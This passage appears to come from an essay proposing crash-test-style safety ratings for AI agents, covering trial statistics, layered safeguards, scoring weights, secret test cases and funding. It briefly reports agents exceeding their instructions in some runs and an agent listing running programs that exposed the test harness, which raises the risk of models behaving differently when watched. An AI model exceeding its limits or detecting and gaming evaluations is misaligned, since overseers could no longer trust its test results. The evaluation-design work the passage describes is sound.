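IIHS's three trials per test are reasonable for a car whose alert timer behaves almost identically each time, but AI models vary more. In Serdar and Mertayak's benchmark, one configuration of DeepSeek V4 Pro gave the right answer in most of its five attempts for 93.4% of scenarios, but in all five for only 79.2%. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) therefore measures reliability by the share of tasks that succeed on every attempt.

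Suppose an agent fails with probability *p* in each independent trial. The chance that it passes *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean result leaves plausible at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Trials without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
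| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

An agent that passes three trials without a failure could still fail more than half the time. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) also gives 299 trials for a failure rate of 1%. The scope test uses 299 trials because testers can automate it with little effort and a failed block can be serious.

Good agents can fail a test that requires a perfect record. An agent that fails 1% of the time has a 55% chance of getting through 60 trials without a failure. The rater can allow some failures if it runs more trials. *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates that, at 90% confidence, a tester can show a failure rate below 5% with 45 trials and no failures, 77 trials and one failure, or 105 trials and two. At 95% confidence, the tester needs 59, 93 and 124 trials. The agent with the 1% failure rate would pass the 124-trial test, which allows two failures,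 about 87% of the time.

The formula assumes independent trials, so the tasks should vary. Sixty runs of one task mostly show how reliably the agent handles that task. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) notes that one OpenAI result counts repeated runs of a single task, while an Anthropic result counts different tasks with many attempts at each. The two results therefore can't be compared directly. A reported failure rate of 0% might be rounded, so a rater should always publish the number of failures and trials.

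Testing cannot rule out very rare disasters. By Kaur's calculation, even 100,000 clean tests provide little evidence about harms that occur less often than about once in 70,000 attempts. For those, the rater would have to inspect how the software enforces its limits. Hsu and colleagues take a similar approach to platforms on which a bank's staff build many agents. They rely mainly on the design of the platform's controls and use attacks to look for cases where those controls fail.

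### How the safeguards work together

Suppose an agent makes 50 harmful proposals. Scope limits block 60% of them, which leaves 20. Half of those go to a person, who catches 30%, or three out of ten. The agent carries out the other 17. If *b* is the share blocked, *r* the share of the remainder referred to a person and *c* the share that the person catches, the number carried out is:

50 × (1 − *b*) × (1 − *rc*)

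The table shows what happens when the developer improves one safeguard at a time. Fractions are averages over many such batches.

| Change | Get past the limits | Go to a person | Caught by the person | Carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 10 | 3 | 17 |
| The person catches 60% | 20 | 10 | 6 | 14 |
| Every remaining proposal goes to a person | 20 | 20 | 6 | 14 |
| The person catches everything | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
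| Limits block 80% | 10 | 5 | 1.5 | 8.5 |

Doubling the person's catch rate prevents three more harmful actions, about the same as blocking 67% of harmful proposals instead of 60%. Even with a perfect reviewer, ten harmful actions would still happen, because half of the proposals that aren't blocked never reach a person.

The numbers are invented, and real safeguards affect each other. If the agent refers every remaining proposal, the extra prompts may tire the reviewer. If the catch rate then falls from 30% to 15%, the reviewer still catches three and the agent still carries out 17. The proposals that get past the limits may also be harder to recognise. The calculation also leaves out the legitimate work that tighter limits will block.

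### How the weights change the ranking

In an invented example, Agent A has clear approval prompts and its users catch most mistakes, but its limits are only instructions to the model. Agent B's software enforces its limits, but its approval prompts appear at the wrong moments and are hard to understand. A good grade adds no demerits, acceptable adds one, marginal two and poor three.

| Category | Agent A | Agent B |
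|---|---|---|
| Supervision | Good (0) | Poor (3) |
| Scope | Poor (3) | Good (0) |
| Escalation | Good (0) | Marginal (2) |
| Stopping and undoing | Acceptable (1) | Acceptable (1) |
| Lasting protections | Acceptable (1) | Acceptable (1) |
| **Total, equal weights** | **5** | **7** |
| **Total, scope counts three times** | **11** | **7** |

Agent A scores higher if all categories count equally, but Agent B scores higher if scope counts three times as much as each other category. The order switches when scope counts about 1.7 times as much.

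The right weights depend on how people use the agent. Someone who reviews each email benefits from Agent A's clear prompts. A company that runs agents overnight has nobody to read the prompts, so enforced limits matter more. A rater could publish one overall grade for attended use and another for unattended use.

Some researchers avoid adding up such scores. Pochampally recommends reporting five measures separately, because models that do well on one often do badly on another. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, calculate an overall reliability score but leave safety out of it, because an average could hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%. Hsu and colleagues would not issue a Profile to an agent that misses a safety minimum, however well it performs on average.

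A rating for consumers still needs a simple result. One compromise is to cap the overall grade at one step above the worst category grade. Agents A and B would then both get at most a marginal grade under either set of weights, and buyers could see why from the category grades.

### Default settings and updates

IIHS specifies the car's settings before each test. For example, it normally sets the collision warning to its earliest level and the lane departure system to its least sensitive. A rater of agents would need similar rules, and should test each product twice, once with its default settings and once with its strictest. The first grade would apply to people who never change the settings, and employers could use the second to see what the product can do when configured carefully.

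Needless interruptions matter in both tests, since users may soon abandon a strict mode that interrupts them constantly. If an agent gets a poor grade in its default mode and a good one in its strictest, the developer already has better safeguards and could make them the default.

The grade should apply to the whole product, not the underlying model. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its instructions in 13.5% of runs with one software framework and 18.9% with another.

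It can be hard to tell which model a product is using. Dhuri planned to test a particular model in Codex, but the session files showed that Codex had used its default model instead. Google's Gemini CLI recorded two different models within single steps, and OpenCode's records did not show which DeepSeek model had answered. A rater should therefore record the model, software version, settings and date, and note anything it cannot establish.

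Hsu and colleagues would give each Profile an expiry date and specify which changes cancel it, which require partial retesting and which have no effect. A product rater could rerun the automated tests after any update to the model, tools or permissions. It could repeat the user study once a year, or sooner if the developer redesigns the prompts. Until the retesting is done, the website should mark the old grade as out of date.

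### Keeping the test cases secret

The criteria can be public as long as the test cases stay secret. Developers would know that the agent must ask before permanent deletions, but not which file the tester would use. Serdar and Mertayak have published their 106 scenarios, but plan to use new, sealed sets for later rankings in case models learn the published ones.

If the tests are secret, a rater could also change them unnoticed after seeing the results. Dhuri guarded against this by recording a digital fingerprint of the hidden tests before the first run. Anyone who later sees the tests can check whether they match the fingerprint. A rater could publish the fingerprints in advance and release the test cases when it retires them.

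Testers also have to hide the test from the agent, which might otherwise behave differently. In three of Dhuri's runs, OpenCode listed the programs running on its computer. Two of the lists included the program that managed the experiment, and the third included the gate.

### Who pays?

Having the developer pay for testing would create a conflict of interest, especially if the developer could choose the tester. Kim (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, favours third-party assessment to avoid such conflicts. But someone still has to pay. Dhuri ran out of prepaid credit for one agent and had to test it on fewer tasks, and Zhang and colleagues tested only four families of models, citing computing costs.

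Like car insurers, insurers that cover losses from AI agents have a reason to pay for accurate grades. Large employers could share the cost, because each would otherwise have to test the same products itself. If developers contribute, they could pay a fixed fee into a common fund, while the rater chooses the products and publishes every result. The rater should buy ordinary accounts itself so that developers cannot supply a special version for testing.

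Developers would still need a way to point out mistakes in the tests. Euro NCAP lets carmakers check how the laboratory has set up their car and request changes, but doesn't let them touch anything that could affect the result. If a company's representative keeps interfering, the laboratory tells them to leave.

### Checking the grades against incidents

If the grades are useful, products with better grades should cause less harm in ordinary use. Public incident reports are a poor way to check this because popular products will generate more of them, and Zhang and colleagues warn that their 44 cases may reflect which failures people document and share.

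Incident reports can still improve the tests. After each serious incident, the rater could recreate the situation and see whether an agent with a good grade makes the same mistake. If it does, the protocol needs a new test.

To check the grades, the rater needs to know each product's number of harmful actions per 10,000 actions. Developers would have to agree on a definition of harm and let an outsider audit a sample of their logs. By the method used for crashes, detecting a 20% difference requires about 354 incidents in the group with weaker safeguards. An agent that causes one recorded harm per 10,000 actions would reach that number after about 3.5 million actions. A popular agent might take that many actions far sooner than a fleet of cars could produce enough crashes.

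Cautious companies may choose well-graded agents, so differences between users would remain a problem, as they were with the Nissan owners. Developers could solve this by randomly assigning willing customers to two versions of the same agent, one with better-graded safeguards, and comparing the harm from each. A software company can do this with an update, though carmakers could hardly do it with seat belts or cameras.
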